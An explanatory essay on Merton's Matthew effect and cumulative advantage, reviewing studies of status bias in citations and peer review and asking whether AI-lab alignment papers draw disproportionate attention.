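# Cumulative advantage and the Matthew effect in attention to alignment research

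## What is the Matthew effect in science?

The Matthew effect in science is the tendency of scientists to give a famous colleague more credit than an unknown one for comparable work. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given". The term later spread to education, welfare policy and the study of ageing, and many people now use it for any process in which the rich get richer. Merton's claim was narrower and rested on his account of what motivates scientists. Judging whether the same thing has happened in AI alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend) requires distinguishing his claim from several others that go by the same name.

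### Why scientists compete to be first

In what Merton called the reward system of science, the basic reward is recognition from other scientists who are competent to judge the work. Promotion, money and equipment follow from it. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) ranks the forms that recognition takes. Eras named after a scientist, such as the Newtonian, rank highest. The Nobel Prize is considerably lower, though still near the top, followed by laws and constants named after scientists, medals, elections to learned societies and named chairs. The most common and basic form is the citation.

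A scientist comes to own a finding only by publishing it and so giving it away, and owning it means that other people acknowledge where it came from. Merton and his colleague Harriet Zuckerman traced this exchange to Henry Oldenburg, the seventeenth-century editor of the Royal Society's *Transactions*, who persuaded secretive investigators to disclose their results in return for public credit.

Under such a system, priority, meaning the claim to a finding that comes from publishing it first, matters a great deal. In "Priorities in Scientific Discoveries" (1957), Merton traced disputes over who found what first to the culture of science. He reasoned that a community that prizes originality and rewards it with recognition should expect its members to care about being first. He also thought this pressure could become harmful, and he listed fraud, the hoarding of data and silence about predecessors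 among its side effects. If recognition is the main reward, it also matters whether colleagues give it in proportion to the work.

### Joint papers and multiple discoveries

Merton's evidence for the Matthew effect came mostly from long interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, which Zuckerman had recorded in the early 1960s for her doctoral thesis. He relied on her material so heavily that in 1973 he wrote that the 1968 paper should have appeared under both their names. The laureates said repeatedly that eminent scientists receive too much credit and unknown ones too little. Merton gave their word particular weight because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. That is a good reason to think they were not being self-serving, but the interviews record what successful scientists believed about credit, and nobody had measured the credit or the work independently.

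Showing that credit is misallocated requires comparing contributions of the same quality, and Merton found two situations that come close. One is the joint paper, a single piece of work for which outsiders can seldom tell who did what. In such cases, a physics laureate said, "the man who's best known gets more credit, an inordinate amount of credit." A chemistry laureate reported that people who saw his name on a paper tended to forget the others. Some laureates kept their names off papers for this reason, and Zuckerman found that laureates put junior colleagues first much more often after winning the prize. One laureate conceded that readers would credit him with the whole paper even if his name came last. Junior authors sometimes gained recognition later, because colleagues who saw them do good work alone would revise their view of their part in the earlier papers.

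The 1988 paper adds a documented example. The population geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby collaborated on two papers, which they published back to back. Hubby was first author of the paper describing their method, and Lewontin was first author of the paper applying it to natural populations. By 1985 other scientists had cited the method paper about 310 times and the application paper about 525 times. Lewontin had been better known among population geneticists, the intended readers, and the pair concluded that he had received undue credit for work that neither could have done alone. The citation counts are weaker evidence than they look, because population geneticists had good reason to care more about results on natural populations than about a laboratory technique. The pair's report that colleagues consistently treated Lewontin as the senior partner is stronger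 evidence.

Merton's other situation is the multiple discovery, in which two or more groups independently make the same finding at about the same time. As a young man, one physics laureate was annoyed when a famous physicist got the credit for something he had also worked out. Once famous himself, he suspected that he was getting credit for things other people had thought of first. Merton saw a rough justice in this, though only for those who eventually become famous. He proposed using citation indexes to test whose paper others cite sooner and more widely when scientists of very unequal rank make the same discovery. He knew of nobody who had tried this.

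### Getting credit and getting noticed

Although the effect harms individual careers, Merton thought it might help findings circulate.

Scientists cannot read everything. One study that Merton cited estimated that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, about half of the research reports in the core journals would each reach no more than 1 percent of a sample of psychologists in the first couple of months. Readers therefore look for cues, and the author's name is an easy one. Psychologists relied on it in 15 to 23 percent of their choices about what to read. Merton hypothesized that a new finding becomes visible more easily when a high-ranking scientist announces it. A single paper by an eminent author might be as visible as several independent papers by obscure ones.

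Credit and visibility can conflict in the same decision, such as whether a famous scientist should sign a student's paper. One laureate said that if he signed, the paper might win recognition but the student would not get enough of the credit, and if he didn't, perhaps nobody would read it. Co-authors divide the credit for a finding, so when one gets too much, another gets too little. But a famous co-author can also bring a junior colleague readers the paper would not otherwise have had. Citation counts combine both effects, so a high count for a paper with one famous author doesn't show whether the junior author gained or lost by the association.

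Merton had only indirect support for the visibility hypothesis. The sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole had asked more than 1,300 American physicists whether they knew the work of 120 colleagues. Nobel laureates scored 85 percent, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, winners of lesser awards 38, and physicists without awards 17. As Merton acknowledged, these figures concern whole careers, not particular papers. They also don't establish that awards made physicists better known, since good work may have brought both the awards and the familiarity.

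Merton did not think it foolish to choose what to read by the author's name. Eminent scientists had often done important work before, so readers expected more of their next paper, read it more closely and learned more from it, which confirmed the expectation. The habit becomes a problem when readers judge the work by the name alone. Merton gave the example of the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name somehow came off a manuscript he had sent to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often such things happened. Researchers have since run experiments on the question, showing some reviewers the author's name and hiding it from others.

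### Jobs, grants and facilities

Recognition also brings other advantages. Merton touched on this near the end of the 1968 paper and made it the main theme of the sequel twenty years later. He called it cumulative advantage, a process in which being ahead makes further gains more likely, so small early differences grow.

Cumulative advantage begins when a young scientist meets or exceeds the standards of a strong institution, whether through ability or, as Merton allowed, through chance. The institution offers a post, along with equipment, capable assistants, time for research, colleagues at the front of the field and early news of what others are finding. These make the scientist's next piece of work better or quicker, which brings more recognition and resources. A scientist whose first efforts look ordinary goes to a poorer institution and has to compete from there. Merton was especially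 concerned about late developers, who may drop out before anyone discovers what they could have done.

Institutions can accumulate advantages in the same way. Ten universities received about 28 percent of the $4.4 billion that the US government spent on academic research and development in 1981. In 1983, two thirds of the 500 holders of National Science Foundation graduate fellowships chose one of fifteen universities. Zuckerman found that 49 percent of the future American laureates who worked in universities did their prize-winning research at one of five universities, which together employed less than 3 percent of the country's faculty. Those five also kept 70 percent of the future laureates they had trained, compared with 28 percent of their other doctoral graduates.

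Merton then asked why the concentration was not greater. If leads only grew, Harvard and a few others should long ago have taken everything. He suggested, without much evidence, that several forces limit concentration: ambitious young scientists leave departments crowded with famous elders, poorer universities put their money into a few chosen fields, and governments spread funds more widely for political reasons. The growth of individual leads was also less firmly established than his argument might suggest. Paul Allison, Scott Long and Tad Krauze had followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists and found that inequality in publications increased as the scientists aged, while inequality in citations did not. Merton reported the citation result as unexplained.

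### Four patterns under one name

Current definitions tend to merge four different patterns. Tamara Kalandadze's glossary entry, *Matthew effect (in science)*, covers disproportionate credit, disproportionate funding and the growth of modest early advantages in a few lines. This works as a summary of the literature but is a poor guide to evidence, because each pattern needs different data.

Unequal output is the easiest to establish. In many disciplines, about 5 or 6 percent of publishing scientists write half of the papers. Under Alfred Lotka's 1926 rule, the number of scientists with *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*², so for every hundred with one paper there are about 25 with two and 11 with three.

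Scientific papers receive very unequal attention. Eugene Garfield, who pioneered citation indexing, examined some nineteen million articles published between 1961 and 1980. Only 0.3 percent had more than a hundred citations, and about 58 percent of the articles cited at all were cited exactly once. This could happen even if scientists judged one another's work perfectly fairly, because they differ in ability, working hours and choice of problems, and a few papers may be much more useful than the rest.

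A status effect is the part of the attention a work receives that is due to its author's standing, with quality held constant. Raw comparisons between famous and obscure authors cannot isolate it. Merton mentioned a finding that future laureates, in the five years before their prizes, collected 30 times as many citations as the average author. He rightly called this suggestive at best, since people about to win a Nobel Prize have usually written unusually good papers. Stephen Cole came closer to isolating the effect by matching physicists' papers on their later citations and then checking whose papers had been recognized sooner.

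Showing cumulative advantage requires following the same people or institutions over time and establishing that the earlier gain caused the later one. This is difficult because a talented researcher who wins grants in the first and fifth years leaves the same record as a lucky one whose first grant paid for the work that won the second.

A status effect and cumulative advantage can each occur without the other. Referees might favour famous names by a small, fixed margin that never leads to a job. A funder could hand out grants by lottery, and the winners could use the money to build better laboratories and write better papers. Their lead would then grow even if every reader judged papers without seeing the author's name. A lopsided distribution of citations, in physics or in alignment research, is a reason to look for these effects, but it doesn't establish either one.

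### Who does alignment research, and where it appears

Alignment researchers work in a wider range of institutions than Merton's physicists did. Some work at labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work at universities, for instance at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, or at non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Governments have also entered the field, notably through the UK AI Security Institute. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws on papers from all these kinds of organisation, though it covers AI safety, which is broader than alignment and includes governance and forecasting groups. Companies do not necessarily produce most of the work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which also uses a broad category, counts 438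 papers on safety and reliability from the universities in its sample and 255 from the companies.

Other alignment researchers work outside these employers. Fellowship programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with an experienced mentor for a few months, and the two often write a paper together, which raises Merton's problem of an unknown author publishing alongside a known one. Independent researchers live on small grants or savings and may have no institutional affiliation.

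Publication is just as mixed. Much of the work appears as preprints, which authors post online before peer review or without it. Labs also publish on their own websites, sometimes at length and without sending the work to a journal. Many ideas first appear as posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk has long been a topic, or on the related Alignment Forum. All of these carry a date, so priority is often easy to establish. Recognition is less reliable, because citation databases cover preprints far better than web pages and posts, and authors do not always feel obliged to cite a forum post in a formal paper. Under the rules that Merton described, a lab has no claim to a discovery it keeps to itself.

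His argument depends on comparing work of similar quality, and similar quality is harder to establish in alignment research than in chemistry. Much alignment research is meant to apply to systems more capable than the ones researchers can test it on, so a method may succeed in the experiment and still fail at its purpose, and nobody may find out for years. Researchers disagree about which problems matter, so two competent referees can differ over whether a paper is progress at all. Outsiders often cannot repeat an experiment on a model whose internals the lab has not released. Cole's use of later citations to measure quality does not solve the problem, because if early attention to a well-known author produces later citations, the measure already includes the effect it is supposed to hold constant. Readers who cannot easily judge a piece of work also have more reason to rely on the author's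 reputation.

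## Does an author's standing attract attention when the work is the same?

Famous researchers may get more attention because they write better papers, so a raw comparison of citations cannot show how much of that attention comes from their status. Controlling for an author's ability only partly solves this problem, because the same scientist writes both strong and weak papers. Isolating the effect of status requires comparing the attention the same work receives as its author's standing changes.

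Researchers have two main ways to separate the effect of an author's standing from the quality of the work. Some track citations to papers published before their authors won a prize or had another public success. The prize cannot improve a paper that was already published, so a later rise in citations probably reflects a change in how readers see the author. Others run experiments in which readers judge the same manuscript under different authors' names, or in which only some readers see the name.

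### Papers published before a prize

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, periodically appoints leading life scientists as investigators. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012; published in *Management Science* in 2014) used these appointments to test Merton's claim. An appointment is a major honour, but it also brings a large research budget, which could make an investigator's later papers better. The main test therefore covers only papers from before the appointment.

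The team started with 424 scientists whom HHMI appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003, and a comparison group of 2,375 scientists who had won early-career awards in the same fields. For each paper that a future investigator had published, it looked for a twin by a scientist in the comparison group. The twin had to have the same journal and year, a similar number of authors, the scientist in the same place in the author list, and almost the same number of citations up to the year before the appointment. Just under half of the papers had a suitable twin, which left 3,636 pairs.

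The twin papers were cited at similar rates until one author joined HHMI, after which that author's paper was cited slightly more for a short time. Almost all of the gain went to recent papers. Those published two or more years before the appointment showed no clear rise on average. Papers from the year just before it gained about three extra citations in the first year and 24 over ten years, compared with a total of 68 for a typical twin. That gain would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The economists called this relatively small, though still meaningful. It might matter a good deal to a scientist with one promising recent paper, but only 549 of the 3,636 pairs were published in the year before the appointment.

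Looser comparisons gave larger estimates of the effect. When the team matched scientists but not their papers, and counted papers written after the appointment, HHMI investigators' papers received about ten more citations each than the comparison group's. Comparing only papers from the same journal removed more than a third of that gap. Studies that adjust only for the author's ability are therefore likely to overstate the effect of status.

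Readers relied on the award most when they had few other signs of a paper's quality. Among the recent papers, the boost was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was concentrated in papers that used new concepts, judged by the age of their indexing keywords, and in papers that drew heavily on work outside their own field. Investigators who were less cited before the award gained about 2.9 citations a year per paper, compared with about 0.3 for those who were already highly cited. Azoulay told MIT News that the award adds little to a paper published in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*.

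Some of the later rise in citations to recent papers might be recognition they would have earned anyway. HHMI's selectors choose scientists whose work they expect to prove important, and a scientist's newest paper may be the reason they expect it. A year-old paper has few citations, so matching on citations is a poor check of its quality. Azoulay and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that the selectors themselves did the extra citing, by showing that most of the extra citations came from outside the scientific elite from which HHMI draws its selectors. The comparison scientists had all won respected prizes, so the study measures the effect of gaining status when already well regarded and cannot show how much a name helps someone who starts with none.

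### A first big success in economics

Economists agree almost unanimously on which five journals are the best in their field. In *The golden leap*, Doleac, Hengel and Mohnen (2025) use an author's first article in one of these journals the way the HHMI study uses the appointment. They collected the earlier papers of 3,897 economists and tracked citations to each paper from ten years before that first article to ten years after it.

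Citations to the earlier papers jumped by about one to three per paper per year around the time the joint article came out. The increase was larger for women. Their earlier papers had previously attracted fewer citations than those of their male co-authors, but afterwards attracted more.

Such a jump could come from readers who discover the older work, or from readers who already knew it and now have a reason to cite it, such as the chance that its author will referee their next submission. To separate these, Doleac and colleagues looked at two groups in which other economists probably knew the earlier work well before the article appeared. The first was earlier papers that the new article itself cited, since economists usually circulate their manuscripts for years before publication. The second was authors who had first released the article through the National Bureau of Economic Research,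 whose working papers are very widely read. Citations still rose in both groups, which suggests that some of the citing was strategic, but the difference between men and women almost disappeared. The women's extra gain therefore seems to have come from readers who had overlooked good work until its author became better known, which is consistent with Merton's idea that a famous name might help findings circulate.

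The size of the jump is less certain than the size of the HHMI boost because the earlier papers had no twins. The estimate assumes that their citations would have continued much as before without the top-five article. But an economist whose ideas are catching on may reach a top journal just as citations to the older papers start to climb. A new article can also make an old one more useful, particularly by building on it, which gives other economists an ordinary scholarly reason to cite both. The evidence of strategic citing is therefore weaker for papers that the new article cited. Doleac and colleagues also note that they have no comparison with equally good articles published elsewhere. They found a boost about half as large after publications in lesser journals, so much of the gain may follow from any new publication.

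### Reviewers who see the names

Citations accumulate over years and for many reasons. Peer review is easier to control because organisers can decide which reviewers learn who wrote a paper. Reviewers know the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

The program chairs of a 2017 computer science conference on web search and data mining used single-blind and double-blind reviewing at the same time. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, report that the experiment covered 500 papers. Nearly all had four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and affiliations. Tomkins and colleagues used the scores of the two blind reviewers as a measure of each paper's quality and tested whether the other two favoured certain authors more than quality would predict.

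Seeing authors' names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would rate a paper positively by 1.63 if the paper had a famous author, defined as someone with at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least a hundred overall. The multiplier was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. These effects would raise a 25 percent chance of a positive review to about 35 percent for a paper with a famous author and 41 percent for one from a top company. The estimates were imprecise. For famous authors, the data were consistent with any multiplier from just above 1 to about 2.5.

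Authors' names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. Before reviewing, committee members bid for papers that interested them. Those who could see the names bid for about 20 papers on average, compared with 25 for those who could not, and their bids modestly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

This makes the two groups' scores harder to compare, because a reviewer who could see the names might have bid for a paper after liking the author's previous work, while a blind reviewer chose it for its title and abstract. The experiment also ended before the committee discussed the papers or made decisions, so it cannot show how many acceptances changed because reviewers could see the names.

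*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) raises a more serious statistical problem. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38, so their scores were a rough guide to its quality. If famous authors do write better papers, a rough measure will miss part of their advantage, and the analysis may then attribute the missing part to fame. The 2019 paper shows that under such conditions the method can have a probability of 0.5 or more of reporting a bias that does not exist, even when its nominal false alarm rate is below 0.05. The reviewers may still have been biased, but the method may not reliably separate the effect of an author's name from the quality of the work.

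The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analyses 5,027 ICLR submissions and finds that the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly after the change. This evidence is closer to alignment research than evidence from biology or economics, since alignment researchers also submit to ICLR. But the organisers did not randomly assign papers to the old or new rules, and a fast-growing conference may change in other ways from year to year.

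### One manuscript under different names

Researchers can avoid estimating quality if every reviewer reads the same manuscript. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tried something close to this in a study that Tomkins and colleagues describe. They resubmitted twelve published articles to the journals that had printed them, with invented authors and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws. The result is hard to interpret because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names. Reviewers often disagree, so some of the articles might have been rejected anyway.

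*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's standing affects how reviewers treat the same paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with some 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper and showed them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The paper had not appeared online, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

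The main comparison covers 313 reports by reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named nobody. They learned the author's name, if at all, only when they opened the manuscript, so the name could not have affected who agreed to review. Their recommendations were:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
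| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Smith's name helped the paper more than Inoua's name hurt it, although both differences were statistically significant. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks for the paper's organisation, its tables and the support for its conclusions, all of which they could check in the paper itself.

The author's name also affected who was willing to review the paper. In another part of the experiment, the invitation included a name, and 38.5 percent of those who replied agreed to review the paper when the name was Smith, compared with 28.5 percent when it was Inoua. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation then judged the paper less harshly than those who learned his name later. A little-known author may therefore reach fewer but somewhat friendlier readers, and an experiment that assigns readers would not show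 this.

Huber and colleagues give the cleanest evidence that a name can change the judgment of identical work, but they tested only one paper and one pair of authors. Smith's Nobel prize gives him about as much standing as an economist can have, and few famous researchers would move reviewers as far. The two names may also have differed in more than fame, since reviewers may infer an author's background from a name. Some of the reviewers' trust may have been reasonable, because Smith's record gave grounds to expect competent work from him even if they could not check every step. But the size of the gap suggests that many trusted him well beyond what his record justified.

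### When an affiliation changes little

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts. Within each discipline, only the authors' listed affiliation changed, between a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one and a less prestigious one abroad. On a scale from 4 to 20, any plausible average difference between these versions was smaller than 0.3 points. Only two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the less prestigious university. Rebecca Blank's earlier experiment at the *American Economic Review*, which randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review, found no significant difference between the two for authors at the very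 best or the lowest-ranked institutions.

These results need not contradict the others. Readers can infer little about a particular author from a university's name, whereas a famous scientist's name reminds them of a body of work. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that their respondents may also have cared less about the outcome than real reviewers do, because nothing depended on their ratings. More important for attention, the researchers gave each scientist an abstract and asked for a careful reading. They acknowledge that readers might ordinarily skip work from an obscure university, or read it and cite someone better known. The bids at the computer science conference and the replies to Huber's invitations fit this suggestion, because they are evidence that names affect what people choose to read.

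An author's standing can therefore change how readers treat the same work, but the size of the effect varies widely. It was large when a Nobel laureate's name appeared on an unfamiliar manuscript, modest for papers from the year before an HHMI appointment, and close to zero for older HHMI papers and for the abstracts on which only the university changed.

### Language models as readers

Researchers now also find papers by asking language models for references. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) took papers from leading AI conferences, hid the identity of the works cited in the text and asked models, including GPT-4, to supply references. The suggestions resembled the human authors' choices but favoured highly cited papers more strongly. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for publication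 year, venue, title length and number of authors.

The models therefore exaggerated the human preference for much-cited papers, though not necessarily because of reputation. A much-cited paper appears more often in a model's training text, so the model is more likely to recall it correctly, and this alone could produce the bias. The experiment also did not hold the quality of the cited papers fixed, and a paper's citation count is not the same as its author's standing. The result bears more directly on cumulative advantage. If researchers adopt such suggestions, papers that are already well known will gain further citations, whoever wrote them. The experiment did not examine whether researchers do adopt them. It also tested models that answered from memory, and a newer system that searches a database first might behave differently, depending on how the database ranks its results.

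### What to expect in alignment research

The HHMI results suggest that an author's standing matters most when a paper's quality is hard to judge. The boost was larger for papers on new concepts, papers that cross fields and papers published outside prestigious journals. Much alignment research has all of these features. It uses terms that are only a few years old and borrows from machine learning, philosophy and economics, and many authors post it online without peer review. If the pattern carries over, an author's standing should matter more in alignment than in an established science, and more for a conceptual essay than for an experiment whose code and model anyone can download and run.

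An author's employer may matter as well as the author's own standing. The closest evidence on how reviewers respond to a lab's name is the 2.10 multiplier for papers from large technology companies. That figure comes from a small conference on a different subject, and *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* criticises the method behind it.

The effect could also be weaker in alignment, because the field is small and its members may already know one another's work, so they would learn less from a prize or a new job at a lab. In the economics study, women's extra gain disappeared among readers who were already familiar with the earlier papers, though some boost remained for everyone. On the other hand, biologists usually learn in time whether a result holds up, and the author's name should then matter less. Alignment researchers may wait much longer, so an early judgment based on reputation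 could last. None of these studies examined alignment papers separately, so the prediction of a stronger status effect in the field still needs testing.

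## Do alignment papers from AI labs collect more citations, and why?

Papers from AI labs collect more citations than papers from universities, both in generative AI as a whole and on the safety topics that include alignment. However, this evidence comes from citation counts, which can't distinguish readers who came for the lab's name from those who came for the result.

### Shares of papers and citations

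The most detailed comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Sruly Rosenblat. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the records came from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. OpenAlex held nothing from Anthropic, so they also gathered research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They took citation counts from Google Scholar.

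Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so the team used fractional counting, which divides a paper and its citations among institutions in proportion to their authors. Suppose two OpenAI researchers, one Stanford researcher and one independent researcher write a paper that collects 200 citations. OpenAI gets half a paper and 100 citations, Stanford gets a quarter of a paper and 50 citations, and the independent researcher's quarter is excluded from the comparison. The method gives lead authors and minor contributors equal credit. It also assigns each author to a single employer, and an author with one employer in the sample and one outside it counts entirely for the one in the sample.

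On this measure, the companies wrote 1,527 papers and received 119,845 citations, while the universities wrote 3,578 papers and received 78,858. The companies wrote 30 percent of the combined papers and received 60 percent of the combined citations.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
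| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies differ a great deal in how much they published and how often each paper was cited. Microsoft's average was close to the University of Washington's 30 citations per paper. Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, received more than half of all the companies' citations, mostly because it published so much. Anthropic and OpenAI published very little and had much higher averages. Together, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote 21 percent of the papers in the sample and received 48 percent of the citations. An appendix gives lower fractional totals, 1,272 papers for the companies and 3,140 for the universities, but the companies' share of the papers is almost the same.

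### The same comparison for safety papers

Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by searching for keywords and then having a language model check each paper. The six universities wrote more of these papers than the companies did, and Google DeepMind was the only company that published more of them than any single university. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Their lead came mainly from papers on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Papers on ethics and bias accounted for a much larger share of the universities' citations than of the companies'.

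A focus on popular broad topics cannot account for the companies' lead among the most cited 1 percent of papers. The team estimated the probability that a paper would be in this group, controlling for whether it concerned safety and which of eight safety topics it covered. The probability was below about 2 percent for university papers and around 9 percent for company papers.

The regression also does not control for team size, the author's earlier reputation or year of publication. The year could matter because older papers have had longer to collect citations and Google DeepMind's public output fell especially steeply between 2023 and 2024. If the company papers are older on average, their age explains some of their advantage.

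### Who and what the comparison leaves out

The study compares two kinds of well-resourced employer. It has no separate figures for non-profits such as Redwood Research, fellows of training programmes or independent researchers, whose share of any joint paper is left out of the fractional count. These groups have the least institutional standing, so a status effect should be easiest to see by comparing them with lab researchers.

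"Safety and reliability" is also much wider than alignment. It includes privacy, bias, policy and the security of deployed products. Even Strauss and colleagues' alignment category includes work on making models helpful and functional, which any company selling a chatbot would want to do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published only 80 papers between January 2022 and July 2024 in the narrower category of research on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. A search of Anthropic's main research page would also miss some of its alignment research, which appears only on a separate website.

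The team noticed that the database held only an early version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), with no citations. The paper, in which OpenAI researchers described the method behind a forerunner of ChatGPT, had about 13,000 citations, roughly as many as all 433 University of Washington papers in the sample combined (13,010). Including it would raise OpenAI's average from about 278 to about 470. The omission makes the companies' lead look smaller than it was, but because one paper can change the average this much, the average is a poor guide to how often an ordinary lab paper is cited.

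Other research on AI papers also shows that average citation counts can mislead. *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared papers by universities, by companies and by both together. The joint papers received three times as many citations on average as university-only papers, but most papers in every group had fewer than ten citations, and many had none.

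The companies' advantage does not come entirely from a few famous papers. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, compared median citations, which one hugely cited paper barely affects, at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Company papers had the higher median every year. But rankings of institutions can change when all highly cited papers count equally. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 under a very broad definition. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, Google published the most, but Carnegie Mellon was ahead when only highly cited articles counted. In a ranking by total citations, a single paper with 13,000 citations can count for more than all the papers from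 a university department.

### Who writes the conference papers

An online tracker partly shows how alignment research divides among organisations, which citation totals don't show. It covers three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its makers used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those for NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

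The labs lead if one counts every paper with at least one of their researchers as an author. By that count, Google DeepMind has 107 safety papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Together they have at most 232, about a tenth of the total.

The order changes when the makers count only the organisation that led the work. MATS, the fellowship programme, comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic institute, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The rules favoured the non-profits somewhat. A company counted as the leader only if its own authors led the paper, but a fellowship programme could qualify through a mention in the acknowledgements, and the makers admit that they were too generous to Mila. Still, lab researchers evidently join or mentor many projects led by others. A reader who remembers such a paper as the lab's work may be making the mistake that Merton's laureates described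 in readers of joint papers.

Organisations and funders that specialise in safety account for a falling share of these papers. In 2019 the makers could link five of the nine safety papers to an organisation or funder on their list, but nine papers are too few to establish a trend. They linked about a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 combined. For 2026 they linked 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could retrieve, or 16 percent. The specialists are publishing more each year, but output from other researchers is growing much faster.

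The tracker counts papers, not citations, so it can't show whether attention has spread out along with authorship. It also misses much alignment research. It includes only nine papers on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and only five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Researchers on these subjects mostly publish in preprints, workshops and posts. The labs' share of all alignment research could therefore be well above their share of conference papers.

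Attention and influence can also concentrate in individuals. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers.

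Roytburg and Miller checked this figure against two artificial networks. When they kept every collaboration but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the chains. When they rearranged the collaborations at random but kept each author's number of collaborations the same, the figure was 38.3 percent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few authors have many collaborators, and very little of it depends on who works on which subject. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how those authors came to have so many collaborators, which might itself be a case of cumulative advantage. They also give no separate figures for labs and universities, and they leave out citations because they think them a noisy measure of influence. Their results therefore do not show whether the well-connected authors are also the ones whom others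 cite.

### Better work or better-known authors

Papers from AI labs may collect more citations because labs hire researchers who are already well cited. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that AI researchers with more highly cited work were more likely to leave universities for companies. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, on Schneier on Security, reports a much larger difference. In a model built on nearly seven million papers, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. If labs recruit this way, their papers would attract more citations even if the lab's name and resources contributed nothing. Hagendorff and Meding could not tell whether company papers succeeded because of the companies or because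 of this kind of hiring.

Statistical controls can account for some of the differences between authors. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) analysed AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by industry-only teams were 74 percent more likely than those by purely academic teams to be in the most cited tenth after five years. They then ran a regression on about 149,000 papers, using the logarithm of citations in the first three years to reduce the influence of very highly cited papers. The gap in log citations between industry and academic teams was 0.263 before any controls. It fell to 0.184 after they controlled for team size, publication year, field, the authors' years in research and their average h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

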